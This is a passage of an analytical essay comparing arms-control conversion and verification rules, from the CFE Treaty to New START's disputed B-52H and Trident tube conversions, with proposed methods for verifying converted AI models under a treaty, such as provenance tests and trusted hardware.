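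The treaty had a different rule for vehicles that look like armoured personnel carriers but cannot carry an infantry squad, such as mobile command posts. The *Protocol on Existing Types of Conventional Armaments and Equipment* (1990) listed these "look-alikes" by name. Any version of a listed personnel carrier counted unless it was on the look-alike list, even if it could not carry an infantry squad. For example, the BTR-40 CP was the only version of the BTR-40 that did not count, because it was on the list.

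States had to supply photographs of each look-alike's interior. The *Provisions of the Protocol on Inspection* also allowed inspectors to have the doors or hatches opened and look in from outside, though the owner could cover sensitive equipment.

One exception was much more generous than the rules for tanks. The Soviet Union had 10,200 MT-LBs, light armoured vehicles that it mostly used to tow anti-tank guns, and it did not want them to count under the treaty. The negotiators let it turn an MT-LB into a look-alike by removing the left-hand row of seats and welding ammunition racks to the side and floor at six points or more. It could do this outside the reduction sites. At signature it reported that only 1,300 were still unmodified, so 8,900 did not count, almost three times the 3,000 armoured vehicles it could convert under the main procedure. According to the American commentary, the change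 was as effective as those on many NATO look-alikes. That may be true, but a few welds are much easier to undo than a severed gun.

### What happened by the 1995 deadline

When the reduction period ended in November 1995, the parties had reduced 18,295 tanks and 29,129 other weapons, or 95 percent of the required total, according to Wallner's *The Implementation of Conventional Arms Control Agreements* (1997). The German Federal Foreign Office gives a higher figure of 60,000 weapons destroyed by the mid-1990s, perhaps because it includes weapons that Wallner's total does not. The parties' holdings fell by 64,854 weapons over the period, but *Residual Levels*, part of Harahan and Kuhn's *On-Site Inspections Under the CFE Treaty*, notes that some of this decline came from exports and from American forces going home.

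Wallner's totals do not separate converted tanks from destroyed ones, but the quotas limited conversion to a small share of removals, at least in the East. Based on 1990 figures, the six Warsaw Pact states could have converted at most 1,499 of the 13,191 tanks they had to remove, about 11 percent.

Destroying weapons was expensive. Germany, which had inherited East Germany's arsenal, spent an estimated 100 million marks or more on its reductions, even though it sold or gave many of the weapons to NATO allies. Belarus stopped work in February 1995, saying it could not afford to continue and would rather sell its surplus tanks. It resumed in October after Germany promised help, but this was too late to meet the deadline. Wallner thought the cost of the approved methods gave states a significant incentive to export weapons instead, and called such exports "at best a morally questionable undertaking".

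Kazakhstan, Ukraine and Russia also announced that they could not carry out all the terms on time. Some of the trouble concerned thousands of tanks and other weapons that the Soviet Union had moved east of the Urals before signing, where the treaty's limits did not apply. It later promised to destroy or convert 14,500 of them by the end of 1995. Russia completed about a third and objected that the prescribed methods cost too much. In 1996 the other parties accepted a new deadline of 2000 and agreed that, under certain conditions, Russia could leave vehicles outdoors with their hoods raised until they decayed.

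Inspection went better, despite early problems. GAO's *Conventional Arms Control*, a report by the US Congress's audit office, found early in the process that NATO inspectors could not confirm every claimed reduction, because some states gave notice too late for inspectors to arrive or did not follow the procedures. By the end of the reduction period the parties had carried out 2,351 inspections of all kinds, and Wallner reports few serious difficulties outside the war zones of the Caucasus.

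### What a treaty on AI models could borrow

A closed list of permitted results would give inspectors of AI models something definite to check. If a developer says that a model is now a speech transcriber, inspectors can at least check quickly whether it transcribes speech, which is easier than confirming that it has lost its knowledge of nerve agents. A first list might contain transcription, translation and weather forecasting. However, the treaty's list of civilian vehicles worked because the owner had already cut up the tank's gun, whereas a language model fine-tuned for translation may still contain the knowledge needed to make a nerve agent.

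A tank's firepower depends on a few parts that treaty drafters can name, and the tank can still drive after those parts are cut. Drafters cannot specify an equivalent cut for a language model, because the same weights typically contribute to many abilities.

The nearest equivalent may be the model's last layer, which turns its internal calculations into words. A developer could replace this layer with one that can produce only 20 fixed labels, so the model could sort mail but not write a recipe. But this would be like destroying only the tube of an artillery piece, because a developer who kept the old layer could put it back almost at once.

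The order of work under the CFE Treaty is also worth copying. The owner disabled the tank before doing anything useful with it, so an abandoned conversion left an unusable tank. Because abandoning a model's conversion leaves the original in full working order, a treaty could require the developer to take the original out of service and seal it before starting. The developer would report the unfinished model until inspectors had accepted the result, and would have to delete both versions if it missed the deadline. This fallback would depend on the inspectors' ability to confirm the deletion.

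A quota on model conversions would serve much the same purpose as START's cap on removed warheads. If the drafters set it as a percentage, they would need a minimum, because 5.7 percent of ten models is less than one. They would also need a rule like the one that gave credit only for weapons declared at signature. Otherwise, a developer could copy a covered model 50 times, convert the copies and claim 50 reductions while still running the original.

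A treaty on AI models could adapt the look-alike rule to exempt harmless derivatives. Every derivative of a covered model would count unless it was on a list of exceptions, and the developer would have to show that it belonged there. But a list of named models would soon be out of date. Dunay reports in *The CFE Process after the Second Review Conference of the Treaty* that by 2001 the parties had failed to keep their lists of tanks and other weapons current, and Norway complained that inspectors could not be sure which systems the treaty covered. Armies adopt a new tank every decade or two, while developers can release many derivatives in a week. A treaty on models would probably have to list narrow classes of derivative, each with its own test, and let each entry expire unless the parties renewed it.

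## Telling a converted item from an unconverted one

A list of exempt models would help only if inspectors could tell which model they were looking at. Arms control treaties made this a separate condition of conversion. The owner of a bomber had to make it unable to carry nuclear weapons and also distinguishable from an unconverted bomber, meaning that the other side could observe the difference.

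Incapacity and distinguishability are separate conditions, and a bomber can meet one without meeting the other. If mechanics remove the wiring that releases nuclear bombs but leave the outside alone, the bomber loses its nuclear role but looks the same in a satellite photograph. A fully armed bomber with a white stripe painted on it looks different but is just as dangerous. Incapacity limits what the owner can do with the aircraft, while distinguishability lets the other side keep an accurate count long after inspections have ended.

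### Differences a satellite could see

SALT II, formally the *Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (1979), needed the clearest differences because it had no on-site inspections, and each side had to rely on its satellites and other national technical means. An aircraft of a heavy-bomber type did not count as a heavy bomber if it had "functionally related observable differences", which were visible features that indicated whether it could carry out a heavy bomber's mission. A painted stripe would not have qualified because it doesn't affect what the aircraft can do, but a sealed bomb bay presumably would have, since the change visible to satellites is also what stops the aircraft from dropping bombs.

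The Soviet Union promised that within six months of SALT II's entry into force it would give such differences to 31 Myasishchev aircraft that it used as tankers. The treaty never entered into force, so the six-month period never began.

The standard was lower for existing bomber types. A B-52 without long-range cruise missiles had to look different on the outside from one equipped for them, but the difference did not have to be related to the missiles. This was presumably cheaper than rebuilding the aircraft, but it made the visible feature only a label, and the other side had to trust the owner to label each bomber correctly.

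The *Treaty on the Reduction and Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (START) applied its rule to more kinds of item. It required all categories within a bomber type, including training aircraft and former bombers, to be distinguishable from one another. A mobile launcher for a new type of missile had to differ from existing launchers both with and without its missile installed, so that the other side could identify it.

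If the other side could not tell two kinds of item apart, both counted as the more restricted kind. START applied this rule to conventional cruise missiles, and SALT II had earlier applied it to range, counting a short-range cruise missile as long-range unless its external design set it apart. The rule was sensible because the owner could most easily remove the ambiguity.

### Recorded features and serial numbers

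New START could accept less obvious differences because inspectors would see the aircraft up close. According to the *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, the differences had to be visible to inspectors but did not have to be visible to satellites. If the functional change was inside the aircraft, the owner also had to add an external difference. A party that found the differences inadequate could take the matter to the Bilateral Consultative Commission.

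The treaty's database recorded the distinguishing features of bombers that came in more than one variant, such as the B-52G and B-52H. If a country kept the vehicle from an eliminated mobile launcher at a declared facility, it had to give it a paint scheme recognisable in satellite images. Paint was enough because the owner had already made the launcher unusable.

Each missile and bomber also carried a unique identifier, which the owner could not change after declaring it. The United States planned to use its bombers' tail numbers. When a missile was sealed in a launch canister, the owner repeated the identifier on the canister so that inspectors could read it without unpacking the missile. An identifier stops an owner from converting ten bombers, showing the same ten at two bases and claiming credit for twenty, but it does not show whether a bomber can carry nuclear weapons.

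A treaty on AI models would need a number that identifies each model and some feature that reveals what the model can do. The number is easy to provide.

### Identifying an exact file

A cryptographic hash is the nearest thing a model has to an aircraft's tail number. A standard program reads the whole model file and computes a short number from it, typically 256 bits long. Anyone who runs the program on an identical file gets the same number, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file that produces it. A developer could declare the hash of a converted model, and inspectors could later recompute it from the file in the data centre.

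Unlike a tail number, which stays the same when an aircraft gets a new engine, a model file's hash changes whenever the file does. Altering one weight out of 70 billion produces a hash as different from the old one as a newly trained model's would be. Quantizing the model, pruning it, or saving the same weights in another format has the same effect. A matching hash shows that the file is the declared one, but an inspector learns almost nothing from a mismatch. A developer who updated a model every week would have to declare a new hash each time, and one who wanted to disguise a covered model would need to change it only slightly. To recognise altered models, inspectors need tests of whether one model was derived from another.

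### Comparing two sets of weights

If inspectors have the weights of both models, they can use a method from *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025). The method relies on the order of the hidden units in each layer. A layer contains thousands of these units, which are small calculating elements with their own rows of weights. Training begins from random weights, so the order of the units is arbitrary, and the first unit in one model has no special connection with the first unit in a separately trained model. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights but normally leaves each unit in its place.

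The test takes the same layer from both models and measures how similar every row in one is to every row in the other. It then finds the best one-to-one pairing and checks whether the paired units come in the same order. A perfect match in order would happen by chance one time in 24 with four units, and practically never with thousands. The researchers convert the agreement into a p-value, which is the probability of a match at least this close if the models were unrelated, and combine the p-values from all the layers.

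The researchers tried this on 21 published models with the same architecture, which make 210 pairs. The test identified all 69 related pairs, with p-values too small for ordinary computer arithmetic to represent. One of the related models, Llemma, had received 750 billion tokens of further training, 37.5 percent of the amount used for its ancestor, Llama 2. An outside company that made a change of that size would be a new provider under the European Commission's one-third threshold, yet the test still detected the ancestry. The researchers also trained two models that differed only in their random starting weights and the order of their training data. The test correctly found no relation between them.

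This basic version assumes that nobody has tried to hide the relation. A developer can rearrange a model's internal units without changing its answers, and their order then no longer shows whether two models are related. Zhu and colleagues built a second version that pairs the units of the two models twice, using two sets of internal signals that must stay aligned for a model to work, and checks whether the two pairings agree. It separated related from unrelated models in the same collection, even after individual layers had been retrained from scratch. Its output behaved like a p-value on the 141 unrelated pairs, but it is not a true p-value.

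The second version also works on pruned models. Meta made its Llama 3.2 model with 3 billion weights by pruning one with 8 billion, cutting the layers from 32 to 28 and the hidden units in part of each layer from 14,336 to 8,192. The test showed which original layers the smaller model's layers had probably come from. Quantization should be an easier case, because rounding changes each weight only slightly and so leaves each row close to its original, though this is an inference from how the test works.

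A treaty would have to allow for two limits of the test. It cannot distinguish a parent model from its child, or either from a sibling with a shared ancestor. It also classifies a model distilled from another's outputs as unrelated if the distilled model started from its own random weights, so an ancestry rule would miss such models even with access to every file.

### Asking questions instead

Inspectors will often have to work from a suspect model's answers because they have no access to its weights. The simplest approach is to measure how often those answers match a covered model's. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) gave models short random prompts and compared the first token of each reply. They avoided prompts with an obvious continuation, such as "To be or not to", because any two models would complete them the same way. Unrelated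 models also match fairly often on other prompts, so they measured how often the suspect matched a set of control models. If a suspect matched a covered model on 520 of 1,000 prompts and the closest control on 410, the difference would be too large to attribute to chance, and the test would classify the suspect as a derivative.

On more than 600 models, 90 to 95 percent of the test's positive results were correct, and it detected 80 to 90 percent of the real derivatives. The models were small by current standards, with at most 4 billion weights. The underlying idea also has a weakness, because Zhu and colleagues found that Llama 2's outputs were closer to those of the first Llama, which was trained separately, than to those of Code Llama, which was derived from Llama 2. Good control models reduce this problem, but a heavily fine-tuned derivative can still appear unrelated to its parent.

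Shared mistakes are better evidence that one model derives from another than shared answers are. Scholars of old manuscripts work out which copy came from which by looking for inherited variants, and Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026) applied a similar idea to models in *Stemma*. They chose multiple-choice questions that the original model answers wrongly but confidently, whatever the order of the options, and that unrelated models rarely get wrong in the same way. They then counted how often the suspect model chose the same wrong option.

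In one illustration, a derivative of Qwen-2.5-7B agreed with the original on 32 of 40 random questions, and an unrelated model agreed on 21. On 40 selected questions, the derivative agreed on 39 and the unrelated model on 10, which is about what random guessing among four options would give. Across 770 pairs of models, the method identified 87.8 percent of the related pairs at a threshold that wrongly flagged 1 percent of the unrelated ones. It identified 93.5 percent in a second experiment, which varied how the models were deployed. These overall rates combine different kinds of modification, so they do not show how well the method works after severe pruning or quantization.

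Even a 1 percent false-alarm rate would produce many mistaken accusations in a large search. If inspectors screened 10,000 models of which 200 descended from a covered one, they would find about 176 of the 200 and wrongly flag 98 others, so more than a third of their accusations would be mistaken. Query tests therefore look better suited to choosing models for closer inspection than to proving a violation.

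*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a training-order test that gives much firmer control over false alarms. Developers normally shuffle their training data, and a model memorizes passages from late in its training slightly better than earlier ones. The test takes a sample of the covered model's training passages, measures the probability the suspect model assigns to each, and checks whether the probabilities rise with the passages' position in the training order. Because that order is random, a model with no connection to the training run would show this trend only by chance. Some passages are easier to predict than others, so the researchers also subtract an unrelated model's probabilities to reduce noise.

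The effect is tiny, with correlations between 0.001 and 0.1, but it is clear over enough passages. The researchers tested more than 40 fine-tuned models with between 1 billion and 12 billion weights, and obtained p-values of about 10⁻⁸ or lower for all but six. In three of the exceptions, the fine-tuning had badly damaged the model's ability to predict ordinary text, so anyone who escaped the test that way would have been left with a worse model. The test also suggested that pythia-2.8b-deduped, a model widely used in research, was trained on a different version of the data from the one in its public documentation. Treaty inspectors would want to catch this kind of false declaration, whether or not it was deliberate.

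The main drawback of the test by Kuditipudi and colleagues is that the developer of the covered model has to reveal training data and its order, which most companies keep secret. They suggest disclosing only part of this information, such as the order of the Wikipedia articles. The test can also require millions of tokens of queries.

| Test | Needed from the covered model | Needed from the suspect model |
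|---|---|---|
| File hash | Declared hash | The exact file |
| Weight comparison (Zhu and colleagues) | Weights | Weights |
| Agreement on prompts (Nikolić and colleagues) | Answers | Answers |
| Shared mistakes (Zhang and colleagues) | Probabilities for each answer option | Answers |
| Training order (Kuditipudi and colleagues) | Training passages and their order | Probabilities, or answers from which to estimate them |

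### Descent and lost ability are separate findings

Ancestry tests work on modified models because modifications usually leave most of a model unchanged. For the same reason, these tests cannot distinguish a converted model from an unconverted one. If a developer removes knowledge of nerve agents from one copy of a covered model and leaves it in another, both copies should still test as descendants of that model. This is like being able to identify an aircraft as a B-52 but not whether the Air Force has converted it.

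Inspectors would therefore have to record whether each model descends from a covered model and whether it has the ability. A descendant that seems to have lost the ability could qualify for credit, but one that still has it counts in full, whatever the developer has declared. A model that has the ability but no detectable covered ancestor may be new or distilled, and only a rule based on capability would cover it.

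The evidence for the two findings would also differ greatly in strength. A report might put the odds of a chance resemblance at one in a hundred million, then add that testers had spent two weeks asking about nerve agents and learned nothing useful. The first result does not strengthen the second, but officials reading both in one document could easily think it does.

Ancestry tests would still expose a developer who presented an unrelated model as the converted one, but they would be less useful if the substitute were related to the original. A developer might have saved a copy before training the model on chemistry, and could present that copy as the converted version. A weight comparison would correctly find that the copy and the original are related. To detect this substitution, inspectors could record the original's hash, watch the conversion run and record the hash of the result.

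A developer who wants credit for a conversion has every reason to supply weights and records, while one who is hiding a derivative wants the test to fail. Nikolić and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both assume a provider who is not trying to evade detection. A provider that recognised the test questions could filter or alter its answers, and inspectors would need a large stock of fresh questions because asking one reveals it. A developer who held two models could also try to fake a resemblance between them, since the guarantees against false matches assume that nobody made one with reference to the other.

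A treaty could also require a deliberate mark. The developer would train each converted model to give an agreed reply to an agreed random string, which would give inspectors some evidence of which model was answering. But the reply, like a painted stripe, would not prove conversion. The developer could train an unconverted model to give the same reply, and later fine-tuning might erase it from a converted one. Nobody has found a feature of a language model's weights that lets inspectors see that the ability has gone, as a sealed bomb bay does.

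START's default rule would work well for AI models. If inspectors cannot tell whether an online service is running the converted model or the original, an AI treaty should count the service as running the original. The developer would then have a reason to install whatever equipment is needed to prove otherwise.

### Checking a model without receiving its weights

No developer would willingly give its weights to a rival government. New START's inspectors faced a milder version of this problem. A missile could carry decoys and ballast alongside its warheads, and these did not count as warheads. Inspectors could use radiation detectors to confirm that an object was not nuclear without learning how it was built. Their hosts first examined the inspectors' equipment to make sure it could not be used for anything unrelated to the inspection.

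A trusted execution environment, a protected area of a chip, applies the same idea to computing. It can run code approved by both sides while keeping each side's secrets from the other. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) discusses it as a way for countries to evaluate each other's models. The developer would load the converted model, and the chip would compute its hash, run the agreed tests and release only the hash and the scores. Chips in the developer's data centre would later sign statements that the weights they were running had the same hash, so inspectors would know that the model in use was the one they had tested. The same set-up could compare the weights of the original and converted models and release only the result.

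Cryptographic proofs could reduce the need to trust the chip. The developer would first publish a commitment, a number that fixes the weights without revealing them. For each answer, the developer could then produce a proof that it came from those weights, and inspectors could check the proof without seeing the weights. Producing such a proof has usually taken far more computation than producing the answer, so the method is better suited to spot checks than to monitoring a busy service. It also covers only the answers the developer chooses to prove.

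Most of these methods were not ready for use between hostile states when Scher and Thiergart assessed the field in November 2024. The table's entries on hashing and cryptographic proofs are not from their assessment.

| Method | What inspectors could confirm | Maturity |
|---|---|---|
| Hashing files on site | The file is the declared one | Usable now, if inspectors can be sure the hashed file is the one in use |
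| Trusted execution environment | The tested model is the deployed one | Simple versions expected soon in 2024; existing chips possibly too weak against a determined state |
| Secure processor attached to each AI chip | The chip is doing the declared work | One design thought possible to build and test in under two years, then fit to existing chips |
| Re-running a sample of declared work | The developer's records are accurate | Needs a data centre that both sides trust |
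| Cryptographic proof | An answer came from the committed weights | Sound in principle, but expensive for large models |

Re-running declared work would be particularly useful for conversions. If a developer said it made the converted model by applying a certain procedure to the original, inspectors could repeat part of the procedure and check whether they got the same weights. But this would require a mutually trusted data centre, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order", and the data centre would have to hold the files the developer most wants to protect.

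They also point out that physical access can often make up for missing technology, and that interviews and whistleblower protection could help verify many kinds of claim. In the first years of a treaty, inspectors would probably have to work inside the developer's data centre, hashing files and running approved tests on the developer's machines. New START's inspectors accepted similar restrictions when they read a bomber's tail number from wherever their escorts told them to stand.

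## The dispute over whether American conversions could be reversed

Russian inspectors could read a converted bomber's tail number and look at the work, but Russia still refused to accept that some converted weapons no longer counted toward New START's limits. When those limits took effect on 5 February 2018, Russia said it could not confirm the conversion of certain American bombers and submarine launchers. It later put the numbers at 41 B-52H bombers and 56 launch tubes for Trident II missiles. Russia also objected that the United States had not counted four silos used to train missile crews. That dispute was about definitions, since the United States said those silos had never been able to launch anything.

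The objection mattered because the United States was already at the limit of 800 deployed and non-deployed launchers and bombers in September 2018, according to the Congressional Research Service. Adding back the 97 disputed items would have made 897, about 12 percent over the limit. The dispute was about how large a reserve the United States could keep, because the other two limits were not at risk. Even if all 41 bombers had counted as deployed, the United States would have had 700 deployed missiles and bombers, exactly the number allowed, and 1,439 warheads against a limit of 1,550.

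American sources usually mention 30 conventional-only B-52Hs instead of 41 because they count only aircraft in service. *After New START* (Scappatura and Tanter, 2026) reports that ten of the others were in long-term storage in Arizona and one was lost in an accident. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the Air Force originally planned to convert 12 stored bombers to spare them from destruction under the treaty. The conversions left 46 B-52Hs able to carry nuclear weapons.

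### What the Air Force and the Navy changed

The most detailed public description of the bomber conversion comes from an unsigned letter of complaint that Russia sent to American legislators in December 2018. The defence news site TWZ quotes the letter in *Russia Says Its Own New Weapons Are Exempt* (2019). According to the letter, the Air Force removed an interconnection box and the "nuclear code enabling switch", presumably part of the system that unlocks the weapons. It also fitted a plate to prevent the switch from being reinstalled, removed cable connectors and capped the ends of the wire bundles.

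None of these steps altered the bomb bay, the wings or the pylons, which the aircraft still needed for conventional weapons. TWZ's *USAF Ready To Make All B-52s Nuclear-Capable, Load ICBMs With Multiple Warheads* reports that Mark Gunzinger, a former B-52 pilot, thought the necessary wiring was "probably still in place" and that the Air Force could reinstall the missing parts. Nuclear-capable B-52Hs have a prominent antenna on each side of the rear fuselage, according to the same article, so the two kinds of bomber were fairly easy to tell apart. Russia's complaint concerned the other condition of conversion, that the aircraft be incapable of using nuclear weapons.

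The Navy disabled four of the 24 launch tubes on each of its 14 Ohio-class ballistic missile submarines. A device called a gas generator pushes a Trident missile out of the submarine before the missile's motor ignites. The Navy removed the gas generators from the four tubes and sealed the tubes with steel plates, but left them at full size. New START's protocol also listed a procedure that would have been much harder to undo, in which the owner made the tube too short or too narrow for its smallest submarine-launched missile. The owner was free to choose which procedure to use.

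Russian inspectors saw the first converted bomber by the end of 2015, and they saw converted tubes on the submarine USS West Virginia.

### What "incapable" and "confirm" meant

New START let an item leave the count once its owner had made it incapable of its nuclear role in a way the other side could confirm. The United States argued that "incapable" describes what an item can do now, so an item stayed out of the count for as long as it stayed disabled. A B-52H without its code switch cannot deliver a nuclear weapon, and a tube without a gas generator cannot launch a missile. The treaty did not say the change had to be irreversible, and Russia could find out through inspections if the United States put the parts back.

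Russia argued that an owner should get no credit until the other side could confirm that the converted item had lost its nuclear role, and that a bomber had not lost that role if mechanics could quickly re-equip it. Russia also said it could hardly verify whether the other 40 bombers had received the same changes as the one it had been shown.

This last complaint was weaker, because inspectors could examine more converted bombers on later visits. But Scappatura and Tanter suggest that the Russian objection referred to certain electronic equipment in the weapon bay, which the treaty gave inspectors no way to test. An inspector could see a capped wire but could not tell by looking how much work it would take to make the system function again.

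The United States had the better case on the treaty's wording. New START had dropped START's ban on reversing bomber conversions, and its repeat inspections of converted items would have had little purpose if every conversion had to be permanent. The Congressional Research Service points out that a country might have to demonstrate its conversion procedure, but the other side could not reject it. The two presidents had also agreed in July 2009 that the new treaty's procedures should be simpler and cheaper than START's where appropriate, and an inexpensive conversion can often be reversed at little expense.

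Russia's best argument came from the purpose of the 800 limit, which was to cap each side's reserve of empty launchers. A sealed tube with no gas generator takes longer to return to service than an empty one, but it is still part of that reserve. If the sealed tube is excluded from the count while the empty tube beside it is included, the limit no longer covers everything the parties meant it to cap. The American reading fits the text but weakens the limit, so neither side's position was frivolous.

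Much of the dispute came from the word "confirm", which could mean either that Russia must have a fair opportunity to check the work or that Russia must be satisfied with it. The second meaning would have given each side a veto over the other's conversions, which the rest of the protocol seems designed to avoid. But under the first, a party could inspect a conversion, find it inadequate and have no remedy except to complain. The disputed items also stayed out of the American count while the argument continued. The CFE Treaty, by contrast, kept a disputed reclassified training aircraft in the count until the parties agreed.

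Russia had other reasons to press the point. In the same letter, it argued that several of its new weapons, including a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a nuclear-powered underwater drone, fell outside the treaty. It said American concerns about them had far less to do with the treaty than the converted bombers and tubes did. TWZ saw this as an attempt to soften the impact of Russia's own possible violations. That may be right, but Russia's complaint about the conversions could still be correct.

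### The talks in the consultative commission

The two governments discussed the conversions in the Bilateral Consultative Commission. By December 2018 the United States had offered a cabinet-level written declaration that it did not intend to restore the bombers' nuclear role. It had also offered Russian officials a closer look at the steel plate that sealed the submarine tubes. Russia called the offers "a step in the right direction" but said they were not enough by themselves and asked for further measures.

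The offers might have reassured Russia about American good faith, but they did not change the equipment. A later administration could change its intentions, and inspecting the plate more closely would confirm that it was there without making it harder to remove. The two sides reportedly also considered a joint statement recording their disagreement, but they never issued it.

In March 2019, Russia's ambassador in Washington said Russia would not discuss extending New START until the United States had dealt with the conversions. Sergei Ryabkov, the deputy foreign minister, said that Russia had proposed solutions and that the rest was a matter of American "political will", according to Interfax's *U.S. may rearm some strategic delivery vehicles reequipped under New START*. He did not describe the solutions, but he said the United States could quickly put up to 2,000 warheads back on the converted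 bombers and launchers.

That figure looks too high for the disputed items alone. If each of the 41 bombers carried 20 cruise missiles and each of the 56 tubes held a missile with eight warheads, the total would be 820 plus 448, or 1,268. Ryabkov may also have included the four submarines that the United States had converted to carry conventional cruise missiles. Their original 96 tubes, at eight warheads per missile, would add 768, for a total of 2,036. But Russia's formal complaint did not cover those submarines, and restoring them would have been a much larger job.

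The parties could negotiate in the commission, but it had no power to decide who was right. Russia agreed to extend the treaty in 2021 without any publicly announced settlement, evidently because it preferred a treaty with disputed conversions to no treaty. Ryabkov later called the talks on the bombers "quite thorough and professional", but said the issue had lost relevance once Russia suspended the treaty in 2023, according to TASS's *Russia assumes US will continue nuclear escalation, to plan accordingly* (2024).

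### What it would cost to restore the bombers

The Air Force itself largely settled whether the conversions could be reversed. In August 2024 it estimated that restoring nuclear weapons to about 30 B-52Hs would cost $4.5 million, or roughly $150,000 per aircraft (Albon 2024, *Air Force says restoring nukes on some B-52s would cost $4.5 million*). Brian Knight, an official in the B-52 programme office, said "we know how to do it and it's relatively easy". He thought the Air Force could probably do the work while the aircraft were in depots for planned maintenance.

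Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, had said that restoration would cost a lot. He may have been thinking of a wider set of costs, or disruption to the B-52's planned new engines and radar. The Air Force's figure is more specific and comes from the people who would do the work, but it probably does not include training crews or providing weapons.

A law that President Biden signed in December 2024 allowed the Air Force to restore the bombers. If the Air Force chose to do so, it had to start within 30 days of New START's expiry and finish by the end of 2029. This would give it almost four years to restore 30 aircraft, or about one every six weeks. The cost per bomber was tiny, but the depots set their schedules about two years ahead, so restoring the whole group at a peacetime pace would take far longer than restoring one.

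Soon after the treaty expired in February 2026, Air Force Global Strike Command, which operates the bombers, told TWZ that it could make the entire B-52 fleet, then 76 aircraft, nuclear-capable "if directed by the President". The command's head had made a similar statement in June 2025.

No public order to restore the bombers appears to have been issued by early December 2026. Lieutenant General Andrew Gebara, the Air Force's senior staff officer for nuclear matters, told Congress in April that any change to the force should reinforce the existing modernisation programme rather than compete with it (Gebara (2026), in *FY27 Budget Request for Nuclear Forces and Atomic Energy Defense Activities*). In September the Russian state outlet Sputnik reported that an American campaign to get more B-52s ready to fly was also meant to expand the fleet's nuclear capability (Sputnik Brasil's *EUA dependem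 de B-52s envelhecidos* (2026)). American officials do not seem to have confirmed this.

Restored bombers would also need nuclear weapons to carry. The B-52's only authorised nuclear weapon is an air-launched cruise missile first fielded in 1982, and Scappatura and Tanter put the number assigned to the fleet at about 500. The 46 bombers that had kept their nuclear role could already carry 920. Restoring another 30 would raise the capacity to 1,520 but would not add any missiles, at least until a replacement missile enters service. The extra aircraft would let the Air Force spread its missiles over more bases and replace lost bombers, but they would not double or triple the number it could fire.

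### The submarine tubes

The tubes look harder to restore. *The Aftermath*, by nuclear specialists at the Federation of American Scientists, says reopening them would probably take several months, if not years, and would face significant internal opposition. Congress provided $62 million in July 2025 for conversion work after 1 March 2026. If that sum covered all 56 tubes, each would cost about $1.1 million, more than seven times the estimate for a bomber, though the final cost could be quite different.

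Some former officials wanted the Navy to start taking the covers off the tubes at once. Charles Richard, a former head of US Strategic Command, included this in a list of immediate steps quoted in The Cipher Brief's *After New START America Weighs a New Nuclear Strategy*. But the Navy does not seem to have done it. Andrea Howard, a Navy officer, wrote in *Fewer Boomers. Fewer Tubes. More Adversaries* (2026) that 20 tubes per submarine remained operational, the same number as under the treaty.

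The supply of missiles is again a constraint. Vice Admiral Johnny Wolfe, who runs the Navy's Trident programme, told Congress that building more of the current missile was not practical, because some parts are obsolete and the industrial base is weak (Wolfe (2026), in *FY 2027 Budget Request for Nuclear Forces and Atomic Energy Defense Activities*). The Navy would therefore have to fill the reopened tubes from its existing stock. Reopening the tubes also becomes less worthwhile each year, because the submarines have a limited service life, which the Navy has already extended from 30 years to 42, and their replacements will have only 16 tubes each.

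This evidence supports Russia's claim that the bomber conversions were easy to reverse and partly supports its claim about the tubes, but it does not show that the United States broke the treaty. Nothing public suggests that the Air Force or the Navy restored any converted item while New START was in force, and the restraint on both had outlasted the treaty by ten months. Russia had reason to want this restraint to continue. According to the Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What's Next?*, Russia's foreign minister said a week after the treaty expired that his country would keep to the old limits as long as the United States did too.

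The American argument had a different weakness. It relied on inspections to catch any restoration, but inspections stopped during the Covid-19 pandemic and never resumed. Although Russia bears much of the blame because it suspended the treaty, it had no inspectors checking that the plates and capped wires were still in place for the last several years of New START. A conversion that depends on inspection offers little reassurance when relations are too bad for inspectors to visit, which is when the other side most needs it.

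### How the Chemical Weapons Convention treats a converted factory

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, limits how reversible a conversion can be. Members must destroy the factories where they made chemical weapons, but they could ask permission to convert a factory to peaceful use in exceptional cases of compelling need. Under Article V, the converted factory must be "not more capable of being reconverted" into a weapons plant than an ordinary peaceful facility that does not handle the most tightly restricted chemicals.

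The factory's owner had to destroy the specialised equipment and remove any special features of the buildings. The other members had to approve the conversion, and inspectors had the right to enter the factory at any time for ten years after it was completed. New START did not give the other side a right to approve conversions or a standard for judging the result.

Article V requires that a converted factory be no easier to turn back to weapons production than any other chemical plant. It does not require that reconversion be impossible, because an ordinary chemical plant can be adapted to make some poisons, and the drafters could not have changed that without banning much of the chemical industry.

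A converted B-52H fails this test. It has the original bays and probably most of the wiring, and the Air Force has technicians who know which parts to put back. Equipping a large aircraft that had never carried nuclear weapons would take far more work. The submarine tubes fail even more clearly, because ordinary submarines have nothing that size. To pass, the Navy would have had to cut out the tubes or the whole missile section, as START had required. The Convention's standard therefore comes close to requiring elimination when applied to dedicated weapons. It suits factories because they can be compared with thousands of peaceful ones.

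### Three standards of reversibility

A treaty could set any of three standards for how lasting a conversion must be. The table applies each one to the American conversions.

| Standard | B-52H bombers | Trident tubes |
|---|---|---|
| Incapable now | Met, as long as the parts stay out | Met, as long as the parts stay out |
| Costly to restore | Not met on money, at about $150,000 each | Possibly met, at months or years of work |
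| No easier to restore than to build anew | Not met | Not met |

The first standard costs the owner little and lets useful equipment stay in service. It makes sense if inspections are frequent and the treaty is likely to last. New START effectively used this standard, and Russia objected because it wanted protection against what might happen after the treaty ended.

For the second, the drafters would have to agree on an amount. Time is a better unit than money, because it determines whether the other side can react. Even ten times the Air Force's cost estimate would be trivial in an American defence budget. If inspectors would notice a restoration within two months and their government would need four more to respond, restoration should take at least six. The calculation should cover the whole converted group, since a state that can restore one bomber in a week may still need years to restore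 thirty. It should also include anything else the owner would need, such as extra cruise missiles.

The third is the only one that still offers much protection after a treaty has collapsed. Its drawback is that owners may refuse to convert anything, or may find it simpler to destroy the item. It also needs a sensible comparison, and in this respect a general-purpose model is more like a chemical plant than a bomber. Inspectors under a treaty on AI models could test whether a converted model relearned the dangerous subject faster than a similar model that had never learned it.

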